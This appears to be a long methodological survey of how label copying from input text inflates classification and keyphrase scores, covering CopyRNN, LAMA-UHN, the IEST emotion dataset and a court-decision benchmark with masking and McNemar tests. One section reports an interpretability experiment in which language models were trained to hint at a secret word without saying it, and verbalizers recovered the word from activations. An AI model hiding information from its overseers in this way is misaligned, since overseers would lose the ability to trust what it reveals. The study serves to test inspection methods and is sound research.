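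Another version of XLGen wrote 1,521 labels for 100 of these pages. Of these labels, 75 were new, and at least two of three annotators judged 45 of the new ones correct. For a page about dropping Mentos into Diet Coke, the model wrote "soda", which Jung and colleagues trace to the phrase "carbonated beverages" in the text. For a page about the video site Vimeo, it wrote "socialnetworking" and later "social_networking" and "social_network". They attribute the later two labels to the first. But the page also describes Vimeo as a "social network site", so "social_network" may come from the text. A program would miss that match unless it treated the underscore as a space. The annotators judged only whether the labels were correct, so the study has no figure comparable to the 89 per cent.

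Zhang, Uçar and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Prolific*, reran GROOV on shop listings whose labels were buyers' search queries. GROOV produced roughly one label per listing, even when asked for six. They attribute this to training data in which most listings lack many of their proper labels, which teaches the model to stop early. Their own model has no stop signal and writes as many labels as the user requests. For a listing that begins "PS4 Shenmue I & II", this model wrote "shenmue ps4", which takes both words from the listing's title but fails a verbatim match because their order differs.

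Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the new labels appeared in a list of real queries. The list contained 72 per cent of their model's labels but only 16 per cent of those from GPT-4, a general language model that they had not trained on the listings. Human judges, however, found all of GPT-4's labels relevant. A model can therefore score low on unseen labels because its wording differs from that of a catalogue's users, even if it identifies the topics well.

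A document's label can also come from a different document. *Open-world Multi-label Text Classification with Extremely Weak Supervision* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model writes phrases for short passages, a program groups similar phrases, and the language model writes one label for each group from three typical passages. A second model then assigns these labels to all the documents. If the language model copies "table tennis" from one document, the second model may assign it to another that never uses the words. Comparing each document only with its own labels would miss this copying. Li and colleagues scored the list of labels by how many gold labels had a close equivalent on it.

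Libraries have tried similar systems for subject terms. Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, had several language models write free keywords for publications, then replaced each keyword with the most similar term in the German National Library's vocabulary. This replacement can hide copying. If a model copies "ping-pong" and the program changes it to "table tennis", the final label is absent from the text, so a check for copying should use the keywords as the model wrote them. A string search would also miss translated terms, because the vocabulary is German and some of the texts are English. For example, one English text has "Agriculture" in its title and "Landwirtschaft", the German word for agriculture, among its gold terms.

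Kluge and Kähler also checked 50 records by hand. Their system had found 86 of the 140 gold terms, and they considered 44 of the 140 difficult to infer from the title and abstract. Specific terms that appeared in the text, directly or in paraphrase, seemed most likely to be found. This is consistent with the GROOV result, but they did not count literal matches and paraphrases separately.

Language models sometimes take labels from a book's title and sometimes suggest labels that do not appear in it. *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing Methods on German Scientific Literature* (Kähler, 2025) compares several methods on a book about scientific integrity whose title ends "Conflicts – Reflection – Expertise". A word-matching method suggested "Conflict" and "Expertise", while the language models' top suggestion was "Research Ethics", which does not occur in the title. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject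 Analysis* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 wrote ten terms for a book called "Museum Rhetoric". Only two of them, "Museums" and "Rhetoric", were among the five gold headings, and both come from the title, with "Museum" made plural. The paper reports a recall of 0.2 for this book, although two out of five would be 0.4.

A model that writes labels can learn them in training instead of finding them in the text. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) trained language models to write topics for conversations between eBay buyers and sellers. For example, the label for the question "Can I pick it up locally?" is "Pickup-Availability". Their largest model reached a macro-F1 of 0.54 on the conversations, compared with 0.41 for the better of two classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Verbatim copying can hardly explain that result, because buyers don't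 write in hyphenated topic names. But the model had seen such names in its training examples, whereas GROOV had to produce its 447 labels without having seen them as labels.

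## Scoring the labels that are absent from the text

A classifier cannot copy a label that its text does not contain. The second test therefore scores the cases whose correct label is absent from the input separately from the rest. Simig and colleagues did not publish this score for GROOV. If a classifier predicts absent labels correctly, it did not copy those labels verbatim. Failure is harder to interpret, because an absent label can be difficult to predict for other reasons.

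### Present and absent keyphrases

Researchers often choose keyphrases for their papers that do not appear in the abstracts. For example, an abstract may mention "latent Dirichlet allocation", a statistical method for finding topics in documents, while the keyphrase is "topic modeling". Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Keyphrase Generation*, called these absent keyphrases and scored them separately from the present ones. Most later researchers did the same. Of the 50 models that Boudin and Aizawa reviewed, 40 have separate scores for the two groups.

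Researchers usually stem all words with the Porter stemmer, then separate present from absent keyphrases with the whole-phrase comparison described earlier. About 36 per cent of the gold keyphrases in KP20k are absent, compared with about 55 per cent in SemEval-2010, a smaller collection of computer science papers. These figures again vary between papers. For Inspec, Meng and colleagues report 44 per cent, while Boudin and Aizawa report 21.5 per cent.

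A scoring program also has to split the predictions. Shen and colleagues check whether each phrase in a model's ranked list appears in the text and divide the list into present and absent phrases, keeping the order within each part. Suppose a model predicts "table tennis", "sports equipment", "dining table" and "toys" for the table tennis listing, whose gold labels are "table tennis", "sports equipment" and "racket sports". The present list is "table tennis" and "dining table", with a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. The absent list is "sports equipment" and "toys", with a precision and a recall of 1/2. Wrongly copied labels such as "dining table" lower the present score but don't affect the absent score.

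### CopyRNN

Meng and colleagues trained two models on the titles and abstracts of 527,830 papers. Both write a phrase one word at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. One of them, CopyRNN, also has a copying mechanism, which gives each possible next word a second source of probability:

p(word) = p_generate(word) + p_copy(word)

The second term is zero for any word that does not occur in the text. For phrases that do occur in the text, this mechanism raised F1 for the top five predictions from 0.138 to 0.328 on KP20k, and from almost zero to about 0.3 on each of the other four datasets.

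Meng and colleagues report an average recall on absent phrases of about 8 per cent with 10 predictions and 15 per cent with 50, although the five figures for 50 predictions average 14 per cent. On KP20k alone, recall was 11.5 per cent with 10 predictions and 18.9 per cent with 50. A KP20k paper has about two absent keyphrases on average, so nearly all of the 50 predictions must be wrong, but recall does not count these errors.

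The copying mechanism also helped with absent phrases, raising average recall at 10 predictions from 6.2 to 8.2 per cent. It can help because it copies single words, which the model then combines into phrases that the text does not contain. One of the test abstracts is about video search, and both models correctly found the absent phrases "video retrieval" and "video indexing". The abstract contains "retrieval" and begins by describing how search engines "index videos". *CASPER* (2025), a later study of scientific search, reports the same pattern in another document, where CopyRNN formed its absent phrases mainly by recombining terms from the text.

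A good score on absent labels rules out copying whole phrases, but the classifier may still have built those labels from words in the text. Boudin and Gallina divide absent labels more finely, by how many of their words occur in the text. Only a good score on labels with none of their words in the text rules out both kinds of copying.

A model may also have seen absent labels during training. *The DELICES project* (2021) objects that neural keyphrase models can produce only phrases that already belong to other documents. This is an overstatement for CopyRNN, which can combine words in new ways, but a model can certainly earn credit by writing the standard phrases of a field. For the video search paper, the model without copying wrote "relevance feedback", "query expansion" and "semantic web", which would suit many papers on search engines. Such a model has recognised the field, but perhaps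 not the paper's specific topic. Reporting a separate score for absent labels that were also unseen in training shows how much of the overall score comes from familiar phrases.

### Language models on the same split

Later models have improved more on present phrases than on absent ones. The highest F1 scores that Boudin and Aizawa found for KP20k, counting all of a model's predictions, were 45.3 per cent on present phrases and 11.2 per cent on absent ones, both from models trained for the task.

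In *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation*, Mohan, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested three general language models that received an instruction and the document but no solved examples. The table gives the models' F1 scores in per cent on two sets of scientific abstracts and on KPTimes, a set of news articles.

| Model | KP20k present | KP20k absent | Inspec present | Inspec absent | KPTimes present | KPTimes absent |
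|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 2.4 | 56.8 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 27.7 | 3.8 | 48.3 | 6.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3 mini | 17.6 | 1.3 | 48.2 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The three models in the table all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. A more recent review, *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (2026), describes language models as efficient at predicting both present and absent keyphrases. The three models' results on absent keyphrases do not fit that description.

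Mohan and colleagues also tried asking for absent keyphrases only. GPT-4o's absent score rose from 2.4 to 3.2 on KP20k but fell from 10.6 to 6.5 on Inspec. Llama-3's scores hardly changed, and its score on present keyphrases in KP20k even rose slightly, from 27.7 to 28.2. Llama-3 evidently kept taking phrases from the abstract when told to write ones that were not there, although they had checked that it knew what "present" and "absent" keyphrases meant.

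Exact matching against the gold list also penalizes a model more on absent phrases, because the model cannot copy their wording from the text. Boudin and Aizawa suspect this is why scores on absent phrases are so low.

Chowdhury, Rossiello and colleagues (2022), in *Applying a Generic Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Simple and Effective Keyphrase Generation*, checked their model's absent phrases by hand on a quarter of the SemEval test documents. They judged 64 per cent of the phrases correct, but 58 per cent of those correct phrases were not on the gold list. Exact matching would therefore count only about 27 per cent of the phrases as correct. The model also produced only about two absent phrases per document, while the gold list had more than eight, so recall could not have exceeded 25 per cent even if every phrase had matched.

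### Filtering out the easy questions

Another way to obtain cases where the label is absent is to delete every test item whose input gives away the answer. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) did this with LAMA, a test of how many facts a language model knows. LAMA turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is …", which the model fills with one word. The model tested was BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. As in classification, the model may be copying its answer from the input.

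The first filter deletes a question if the answer appears in the subject's name, regardless of capitalisation. For example, it deletes a question about who makes the Apple Watch, because the answer is "Apple". The filter removed 12 per cent of all questions, but 81 per cent of those about manufacturers and 75 per cent of those about what something, such as Christmas Island, is named after.

A name can also suggest an answer that it does not contain. BERT gave Italian as the native language of the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi, presumably because the surname looks Italian. Guessing from the name gives the right answer for Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French. Poerner and colleagues therefore built a second filter for questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth and death. For each part of a person's name, they asked BERT which language, city or country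 it was common in. They deleted the original question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses for any part. This removed 58 per cent of the questions about native languages.

The remaining set is called LAMA-UHN, where UHN stands for "unhelpful names". The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer was right, averaged over the types of fact.

| Model | All questions | After the first filter | After both filters |
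|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT, large size | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT, base size, with a vector instead of the name | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| BERT, base size, with both name and vector | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

The first filter lowered the base model's score by 6.9 points and the second by another 2.1. For the large model, the losses were 6.0 and 1.6 points.

The third row suggests that BERT's losses came mainly from the names, rather than from the deleted questions simply being easier. For this row, Poerner and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a vector computed from Wikipedia, so the model had information about the person or thing but could not read the name. Its score barely changed after the deletions, so the remaining questions were about as easy as the full set for a model without access to names. The control is imperfect because the vectors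 add knowledge that BERT lacks, and the two models may find different questions hard.

The second filter may remove too many questions because it uses BERT's predictions to choose which ones to delete. BERT can predict Jean Marais's native language from "Jean", but it may also have learned the language as a fact. The filter discards the correct answer either way. The scores after both filters therefore probably underestimate how many facts BERT has learned, while the original scores overestimate it.

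### Tweets without their emotion word

Researchers can also build a dataset in which no text contains the answer. A 2018 competition on implicit emotion (IEST) used tweets that contained an emotion word such as "happy" or "afraid", or a synonym. The organisers replaced that word with a placeholder and used its emotion as the gold label. Classifiers had to choose among anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Datasets of posts that never name the writer's medical condition are based on the same idea.

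The training set had 153,383 tweets and the test set had 28,757, spread almost evenly over the six emotions. A classifier that always answered "joy" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.05. *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018) describes the best system from the 30 teams, which reached 0.7145. People scored 0.45 on a sample of the tweets.

The winning system combined many networks. One component was a language model trained on five billion tweets, which put candidate words into the gap and compared how probable the resulting sentences were. For "I was … to see you here", it gave "surprised" a log probability of −25.76 and "afraid" one of −27.86. If those are the only two options, the probability of "surprised" is

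1 / (1 + exp(−27.86 + 25.76)) = 0.89.

A classifier can often recover an emotion when its name is missing from the text, but it may do so from grammar instead of the situation described. Rozental and colleagues give the example "I'm … than you", for which their model assigned joy a probability of 0.90 and surprise 0.0003. "Happier" fits the gap, but "surprised" would be ungrammatical there. Knowing how people phrase tweets therefore helps with the task, as does knowing what makes them happy or afraid, which may partly explain why the system did better than people.

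Removing a word can also leave a clue to the label. *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo, 2018) reports that the system that came second always classified one cluster of tweets correctly, all with the letters "un" before the placeholder. The program that prepared the data had apparently found "happy" inside "unhappy", replaced it and labelled the tweet as joy. Of the tweets with this pattern, 5,822 of 5,827 in the training set and 1,115 of 1,116 in the test set had the label joy. The exception in the test set originally said "unsurprised".

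These tweets make up about 4 per cent of the test set and 21 per cent of its joy class. A system that has learned the pattern labels them correctly without using the rest of the tweet, while a reader who correctly infers that the writer is unhappy is marked wrong.

The removal also left emoji in the tweets, and an emoji can express the emotion almost as directly as the missing word. Balazs and colleagues' system correctly classified 76.6 per cent of tweets with emoji and 68.0 per cent of those without. When they removed the medical-mask emoji from the 163 test tweets that contained it, accuracy on those tweets fell from 94 to 82 per cent. Anyone who builds a dataset this way should check for such remnants, for instance by testing whether the characters next to the placeholder predict the label.

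### A secret word that the text does not contain

In the emotion task, the rest of the tweet still contains evidence for the answer. A September 2026 experiment removed that evidence too, by using a word that was stored in a language model but did not appear in the text the model was reading.

The experiment concerns a method for inspecting language models. As a model processes a text, it computes vectors called activations for each token, one at every stage of the calculation. A second language model, the verbalizer, describes one of these activations in words. In the version called a natural language autoencoder, a third model rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that bring the rebuilt vector close to the original.

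Like copied labels, such descriptions may only repeat the input. If the studied model is reading about the moon, for example, the verbalizer may write "moon" without revealing anything beyond the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier kinds of verbalizer for this. In one set of tasks, the verbalizer had to name facts about things mentioned in the text, such as a country's currency. With the language model Llama-3, the better verbalizer was right 64 per cent of the time, and so was Llama-3 itself when given the text and no activations. A second language model, Ministral, was right 68 per cent of the time from the text alone, compared with 61 per cent for the verbalizer.

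Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the better verbalizer's on most tasks. So the activations contained enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer from that text alone, though this does not prove that it did.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues trained the studied model, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of invented people. When the people's names suited their countries, the better verbalizer named the correct country in 72 per cent of cases. After a shuffle broke the link between names and countries, it was correct in 3 per cent. When the names and attributes were all made up, it scored zero. It had apparently been predicting the country from the name, as BERT did with Daniel Ceccaldi.

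Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed a test that such guessing could not pass. They trained three versions of each of four language models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then applied verbalizers made for the original four models, without further training, to every token of the conversations. The descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, depending on the model.

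Copying cannot explain this, since the secret word occurs in only 3 of the 384 conversations. The prompts that asked for the secret contained none of the three secret words. However, the models' replies did contain hints, so a verbalizer might have inferred the word from them, much as a classifier infers "joy" from the rest of a tweet.

To rule this out, Torrielli and colleagues looked separately at the positions before the reply, where the three versions of a model had received exactly the same text. At 12 to 25 per cent of these positions, the description mentioned the version's own word; at no more than 2.8 per cent, it mentioned another version's. At one token of the same prompt, for example, the description mentioned the moon for one version, "ship" for another and snow for the third. A verbalizer that relied on the text, or on a general idea of which words are likely secrets, would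 have produced the same description for all three, so the difference must come from the activations.

The percentages are shares of positions in a text, so they do not mean that the method uncovers only 14 to 27 per cent of secrets. They come from only three common words, which every verbalizer had already learned. This and the different kind of verbalizer may help explain why the results differ from those for the made-up people. The result shows that these verbalizers can report something that is not in the text, but it does not show how often they repeat the input when the answer is there.

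### Why a lower score on absent labels does not measure copying

Few datasets allow a comparison on identical texts, so the present and absent cases are usually different documents with different labels. The absent cases are vaguer, and their gold labels may also be rarer in the training data or open to dispute, as were many of the absent keyphrases that Chowdhury and colleagues checked.

To illustrate the effect of label frequency, suppose a classifier has to choose one label for each of 1,000 texts, half of which contain the name of their gold label. A label is common if it has at least 100 training examples and rare otherwise.

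| Labels | Correct when present | Correct when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 320 of 400 (80%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 5 points |
| Rare | 40 of 100 (40%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 5 points |
| All | 360 of 500 (72%) | 215 of 500 (43%) | 29 points |

The overall difference of 29 points overstates the evidence for copying, because most of the present labels are common, most of the absent ones are rare, and the classifier does far better on common labels in both columns. Among labels of similar frequency, the difference is only 5 points.

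To get a single matched figure, we take the difference within each frequency group and weight it by the group's share of all cases:

matched difference = Σ w_s × (accuracy when present − accuracy when absent, in group s)

Each group has half of the cases, so the result is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 points. If the texts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +12 points. These 1,000 texts are therefore too few to establish that the presence of the name makes any difference when frequency is held constant.

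Dividing labels into two broad frequency groups controls for frequency only roughly, since a label with 100 examples and one with 50,000 both count as common. A closer comparison uses the same label on both sides, for example football articles that contain the word "football" and football articles that do not. Label frequency then cannot explain a difference in scores, but vagueness still can, because an article that never uses the word may mostly be about a club's finances. To check for this, human readers can label a sample of both kinds of article without seeing the gold labels. If they also do worse on the articles without the word, those articles are probably harder for reasons other than copying.

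A difference of zero would not prove that the classifier never copies. It might copy "football" when the word is in the text and infer the topic equally well from the players and the score when it is not.

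## Comparing the model with a plain string search

A short program can search a text for the label names and output whichever one it finds. The program contains no information about topics such as football or law, so its score shows what accuracy copying alone can achieve on a dataset. If the program labels 88 per cent of the texts correctly and a language model labels 90 per cent correctly, the model's score is weak evidence that it can identify topics.

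### The steps of the search

1. Take exactly the text that the model receives, or a fixed part of it, such as the opening.
2. Normalise the text and the label names in the same way, and look for each name on the list of options.
3. If one name occurs, output it. If several occur, choose one by a fixed rule, such as the longest name or the first to appear.
4. If no name occurs, output the most frequent label in the dataset.
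5. Score the outputs in the same way as the model's.

The search is a harder test than the gold match rate, which counts every text that contains its gold label. When a text contains several label names, the search also has to pick the right one. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives two French court decisions that show this difficulty. The labels are "cassation" (the highest court), "appel" (the courts of appeal) and "tribunal" (the courts of first instance).

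The first decision, by the court of appeal in Montpellier, names that court near the top and then the tribunal whose judgment it reviews. A search that picks the longest name wrongly outputs "tribunal". A search that picks the name that appears first gets this decision right but gets the second wrong, because that judgment, by the tribunal in Nice, names the region's court of appeal in its first line. Researchers should choose the rule before they look at the gold labels, since picking the best-scoring rule afterwards would overstate the search's accuracy.

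The fourth step gives the search an answer for every text, so part of the search's score comes from guessing. That score therefore needs another baseline for comparison.

### The majority class and Cohen's kappa

The majority-class baseline ignores the text and always outputs the most frequent label. It scores 50 per cent on a dataset with two equally common labels and 10 per cent on one with ten. A string search that scores 50 per cent is therefore no better than the baseline on the first dataset, but 40 percentage points better on the second.

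Cohen's kappa puts such scores on a common scale by removing the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the accuracy. The other quantity, p_e, is the accuracy the classifier would reach by luck if it output each label as often as it does now, but on randomly chosen texts. To compute it, we multiply each label's share of the gold labels, g, by its share of the predictions, q, and add up the products:

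p_e = g_1 × q_1 + … + g_C × q_C

Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that matches chance and negative for one that does worse. Suppose again that 90 of 100 reviews are positive and a classifier outputs "positive" every time. Then p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as the accuracy, so kappa is 0. If all C gold labels are equally common, p_e is 1/C. A search that has an accuracy of 96.5 per cent on two equally common labels has a kappa of (0.965 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.93.

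That last figure shows that kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for copying, so a model's kappa is informative only when compared with the string search's kappa.

### Court decisions from five countries

National court registries publish decisions together with data about each one, such as the type of court. Ovcharov used these data as gold labels for decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. This avoids paying human annotators, but a decision normally states which court issued it and what kind of document it is, so the text often contains the label.

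The classification tasks are to identify the type of court, the form of the document (a judgment or an order, for example), the subject area, or the outcome of a case given only its facts. Some registries lack the data for some tasks, which leaves twelve usable combinations of task and country, with 495 to 998 decisions each. A thirteenth, Czech court type, has decisions from only one court. The search and every model scored 100 per cent on it, which makes kappa undefined (0/0).

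Ovcharov tested nine language models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 3, Amazon Nova Pro, two sizes of Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. None came from OpenAI or Google. Each model received the list of options, up to 6,000 characters of text and an instruction in the language of the decision, but no solved examples. The string search covered the first 1,500 characters of the same text and returned the longest matching name.

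| Task | Labels in the sample | Majority baseline | Search | Search, kappa | Nine models, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 2 | 50% | 96% | 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| French court type | 3 | 33% | 84% | 0.76 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Polish judgment form | 3 | 33% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| French judgment form | 6 | 21% | 45% | 0.32 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Lithuanian court type | 4 | 25% | 49% | 0.32 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
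| Czech judgment form | 3 | 50% | 56% | 0.13 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| Dutch court type | 6 | 17% | 17% | 0.00 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Dutch subject area | 3 | 47% | 47% | 0.00 | 0.21 to 0.55 |
| Polish court type | 3 | 33% | 33% | 0.00 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| French outcome | 7 | 32% | 32% | 0.00 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Lithuanian subject area | 10 | 59% | 59% | 0.00 | 0.36 to 0.47 |
| French subject area | 10 | 34% | 11% | −0.06 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

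The search scores close to the models on Dutch judgment form, where the options are "uitspraak" (a ruling) and "conclusie" (an advisory opinion to the Supreme Court). On Polish judgment form, no model beats the search by more than about seven points.

Every model identified the French court type correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the search. So for at least 15 per cent of all decisions, each model was right where the search was wrong. The models could evidently tell which of several courts had issued a decision. They may still have copied the court's name from the text, using the rest of the decision to choose which name to copy.

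Accuracy alone can mislead, as in the results for Lithuanian subject area. Six of the nine models were less accurate than the majority baseline of 59 per cent, but their kappas were well above zero because they identified some of the rarer subjects.

Labels and texts overlapped partly because every Lithuanian decision was collected with a header from the court portal, which stated the type of case and its subject categories. After Ovcharov removed the header, the search's score on Lithuanian court type fell from 75 to 49 per cent. The remaining overlap is in the text of the decisions themselves.

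### What the search misses

On Dutch court type, the search does no better than the majority baseline, while the models reach kappas of 0.78 to 0.96. Ovcharov concludes that a task can be easy even when the text does not reveal the label names. But the options for this task are in English, such as "appeal", "cassation" and "summary", while the decisions are in Dutch. A decision may well contain "hoger beroep" (appeal), which a model can translate but the search cannot match. The result rules out verbatim copying but leaves open whether the models relied on the same words in Dutch. Searching for the translated names as well would help to settle this.

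English options can also produce false matches. When classifying French texts by subject area, the search scored 11 per cent. It would have scored 34 per cent if it had found no matches and always fallen back on the most frequent label. One likely reason is that "administrative", one of the options, is also an ordinary French word.

The string search's score on the Polish decisions also looks like a product of the matching rule. The options are "wyrok" (judgment), "wyrok_uzasadnienie" (judgment with written reasons) and "postanowienie" (order), each with 332 decisions. The search is unlikely to find the second name in any decision because of its underscore. If it output "wyrok" for both kinds of judgment and got every order right, it would score 664 out of 996, or 66.7 per cent, which is close to its actual score of 66.5 per cent.

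The Lithuanian options are "criminal", "civil", "admin_offense" and "administrative". Of these, probably only "civil" can match, because the Lithuanian word "civilinė" begins with it. A search that found all 249 civil cases and guessed "administrative" for the rest would get 499 of 997 right, or 50 per cent, compared with the actual result of 49 per cent.

A low search score can mean that the texts do not contain the answer, or that the search was looking for the wrong string. You can usually tell which by reading a few dozen of the texts where the search found nothing or found the wrong name.

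### Masking the names

The search shows that a label is available in the text, but not that a model uses it. Ovcharov therefore masked the label names in the same decisions and ran the nine models again on the six tasks where the search had beaten the majority baseline.

For each task, a program replaced the offered names and their inflected forms, such as "wyroku" and "wyrokiem" for Polish "wyrok", with a placeholder. In the Dutch decisions it also masked a court code in the case identifier, because the code identifies the body that issued the document. It did this after cutting the text to length, so that the model received the same part of the decision with and without the replacements. On average it replaced 6 to 10 words per document.

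Ovcharov then ran the search on the masked texts. Its score fell to roughly the majority baseline or below on all six tasks, which confirms that the masking had removed the strings the search relied on.

### Testing whether a loss is real

Both runs use the same decisions, so the fairest comparison looks at each decision twice. McNemar's test does this by counting only the decisions on which the result changed. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong after masking, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If masking made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

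p = 2 × (probability of at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses), with a maximum of 1

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 decisions right before masking and 780 after, with 30 losses and 10 gains. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of error of 3.6 points, which is inconclusive. McNemar's test on the 30 losses and 10 gains gives a p-value of about 0.002. It is more sensitive because it ignores the 960 decisions whose result stayed the same.

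In the benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick labelled all 998 documents correctly on Dutch judgment form before masking and 993 after. With five losses and no gains, p = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Nine models and six tasks give 54 such tests. With a threshold of 0.05, about three of them would come out as significant by luck even if masking never had any effect. The Holm correction guards against this as follows:

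1. Sort the 54 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by 54, the next by 53, and so on down to 1.
3. If a result is smaller than the one before it, raise it to the same value. Cap all results at 1.
4. Count a loss as significant if its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 54 tests at no more than 5 per cent. Maverick's p-value of 0.0625 is the 43rd smallest, so it is multiplied by 12, which gives a corrected value of 0.75.

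The correction probably leaves some real losses uncounted. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 5.6 points on Polish judgment form, with a p-value of 0.01 before correction and 0.15 after it. A loss that is not significant after correction is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the names.

### Scores before and after masking

Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 cases. The table gives the search's accuracy and the range of accuracy across the nine models, both in per cent, and the median change in percentage points.

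| Task | Search, before and after | Models before | Models after | Median change | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 96.5, 51.2 | 99.4 to 100 | 52.3 to 99.9 | −15.6 | 6 of 9 |
| French court type | 83.9, 33.2 | 99.1 to 99.9 | 92.4 to 99.9 | −1.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Polish judgment form | 66.5, 33.2 | 67.1 to 73.8 | 57.1 to 70.6 | −8.3 | 6 of 9 |
| French judgment form | 45.0, 16.9 | 54.3 to 77.5 | 31.4 to 74.5 | −13.9 | 7 of 9 |
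| Lithuanian court type | 48.8, 25.1 | 72.9 to 98.6 | 50.3 to 95.7 | −14.8 | 8 of 9 |
| Czech judgment form | 56.3, 45.8 | 57.8 to 95.5 | 44.9 to 91.3 | −15.5 | 8 of 9 |

The largest loss was on Dutch judgment form, where the smaller Qwen3 model fell 47.5 points, from 99.8 to 52.3 per cent. It would have got 50 per cent by always giving the same answer. Three other models labelled at least 99 per cent of the masked documents correctly, so the documents still contained enough evidence, which the smaller Qwen3 model apparently did not use.

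Claude Sonnet 5's only significant loss was 4.2 points on Czech judgment form. Its scores on the other five tasks each changed by less than one point.

### Printed names that the models did not need

The search did well on both Dutch judgment form and French court type, but masking affected the two very differently. On French court type, the search found the right court in 84 per cent of the decisions, yet the median loss from masking was only 1.1 points.

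French decisions contain plenty of other evidence. The tribunal in Nice calls its ruling a "jugement", while the higher courts call theirs an "arrêt". Decisions of the highest court also have a "pourvoi" (appeal to that court) number. A model that has learned these words can classify decisions without the names, though it may still use the names when they are there.

On the Czech decisions, by contrast, the search was barely better than the majority baseline, with a kappa of 0.13, yet the median loss was about as large as on Dutch judgment form. The search may have scored low because it picks the longest name it finds. The two main options are "nález" (a judgment of the Constitutional Court) and "usnesení" (an order), and a judgment often mentions the order under review. The search then picks the longer name, as it did for the Montpellier decision. The models seem to have used the names better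 than the search did, so the search's low score was a poor guide to how much the models relied on the names.

### Equal scores from different methods

Before masking, Llama 3.3 scored 69.4 per cent on Polish judgment form and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.7, against 66.5 for the search. After masking, the search fell to about 33 per cent, while Llama 3.3 scored 70.6, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 68.9 and the weakest model scored 57.1. If the models had just been looking for "wyrok" and "postanowienie" in the text, which the scores before masking could not rule out, they should have fallen to about 33 per cent too.

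The options suggest how the model could match the search's score by a different method. A model that tells orders from judgments by their content, but cannot tell which judgments the registry counts as having written reasons, would also get about two-thirds right. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the model works like the search. Checking decision by decision whether the model fails where the search fails is more informative.

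### Differences between models that the names conceal

On Dutch judgment form, the nine models were within 0.6 points of one another with the names in place, but the best and the worst were 47.6 points apart with the names masked. The gap also widened on the other five tasks, though by less. On French court type, for example, it grew from 0.8 to 7.5 points.

Ovcharov also compared the models using McNemar's test, and called a model the leader on a task only if it beat each of the others after a Holm correction. With the names in place, only two of the twelve tasks had a leader, a different model each time. After masking, two of the six tasks had a leader, Claude Sonnet 5 in both cases. A buyer who saw only the unmasked scores might have concluded that the models were interchangeable for this work.

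One model's result is not enough to judge the dataset. Testing only Claude Sonnet 5 would have suggested that the names hardly matter, while testing only the smaller Qwen3 model would have suggested that Dutch judgment form is impossible to classify without them. Ovcharov recommends that anyone who builds a benchmark from court registries report the majority baseline, the string search score and several models' masked scores for each task.

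### Remaining clues and scoring errors

Masking the label names leaves other clues to the label, such as the office names and case-number prefixes that Ovcharov points to. Every "conclusie" in the Dutch sample comes from the Procurator General's office at the Supreme Court, so a model can infer the label from the office name. In Lithuania, a case number that begins with "e2A" belongs to a civil appeal. Claude Sonnet 5's steady scores may therefore reflect better use of these clues as much as better understanding of the decisions. Court decisions are also public, so a model might recall the masked word if the decision was in its pretraining text.

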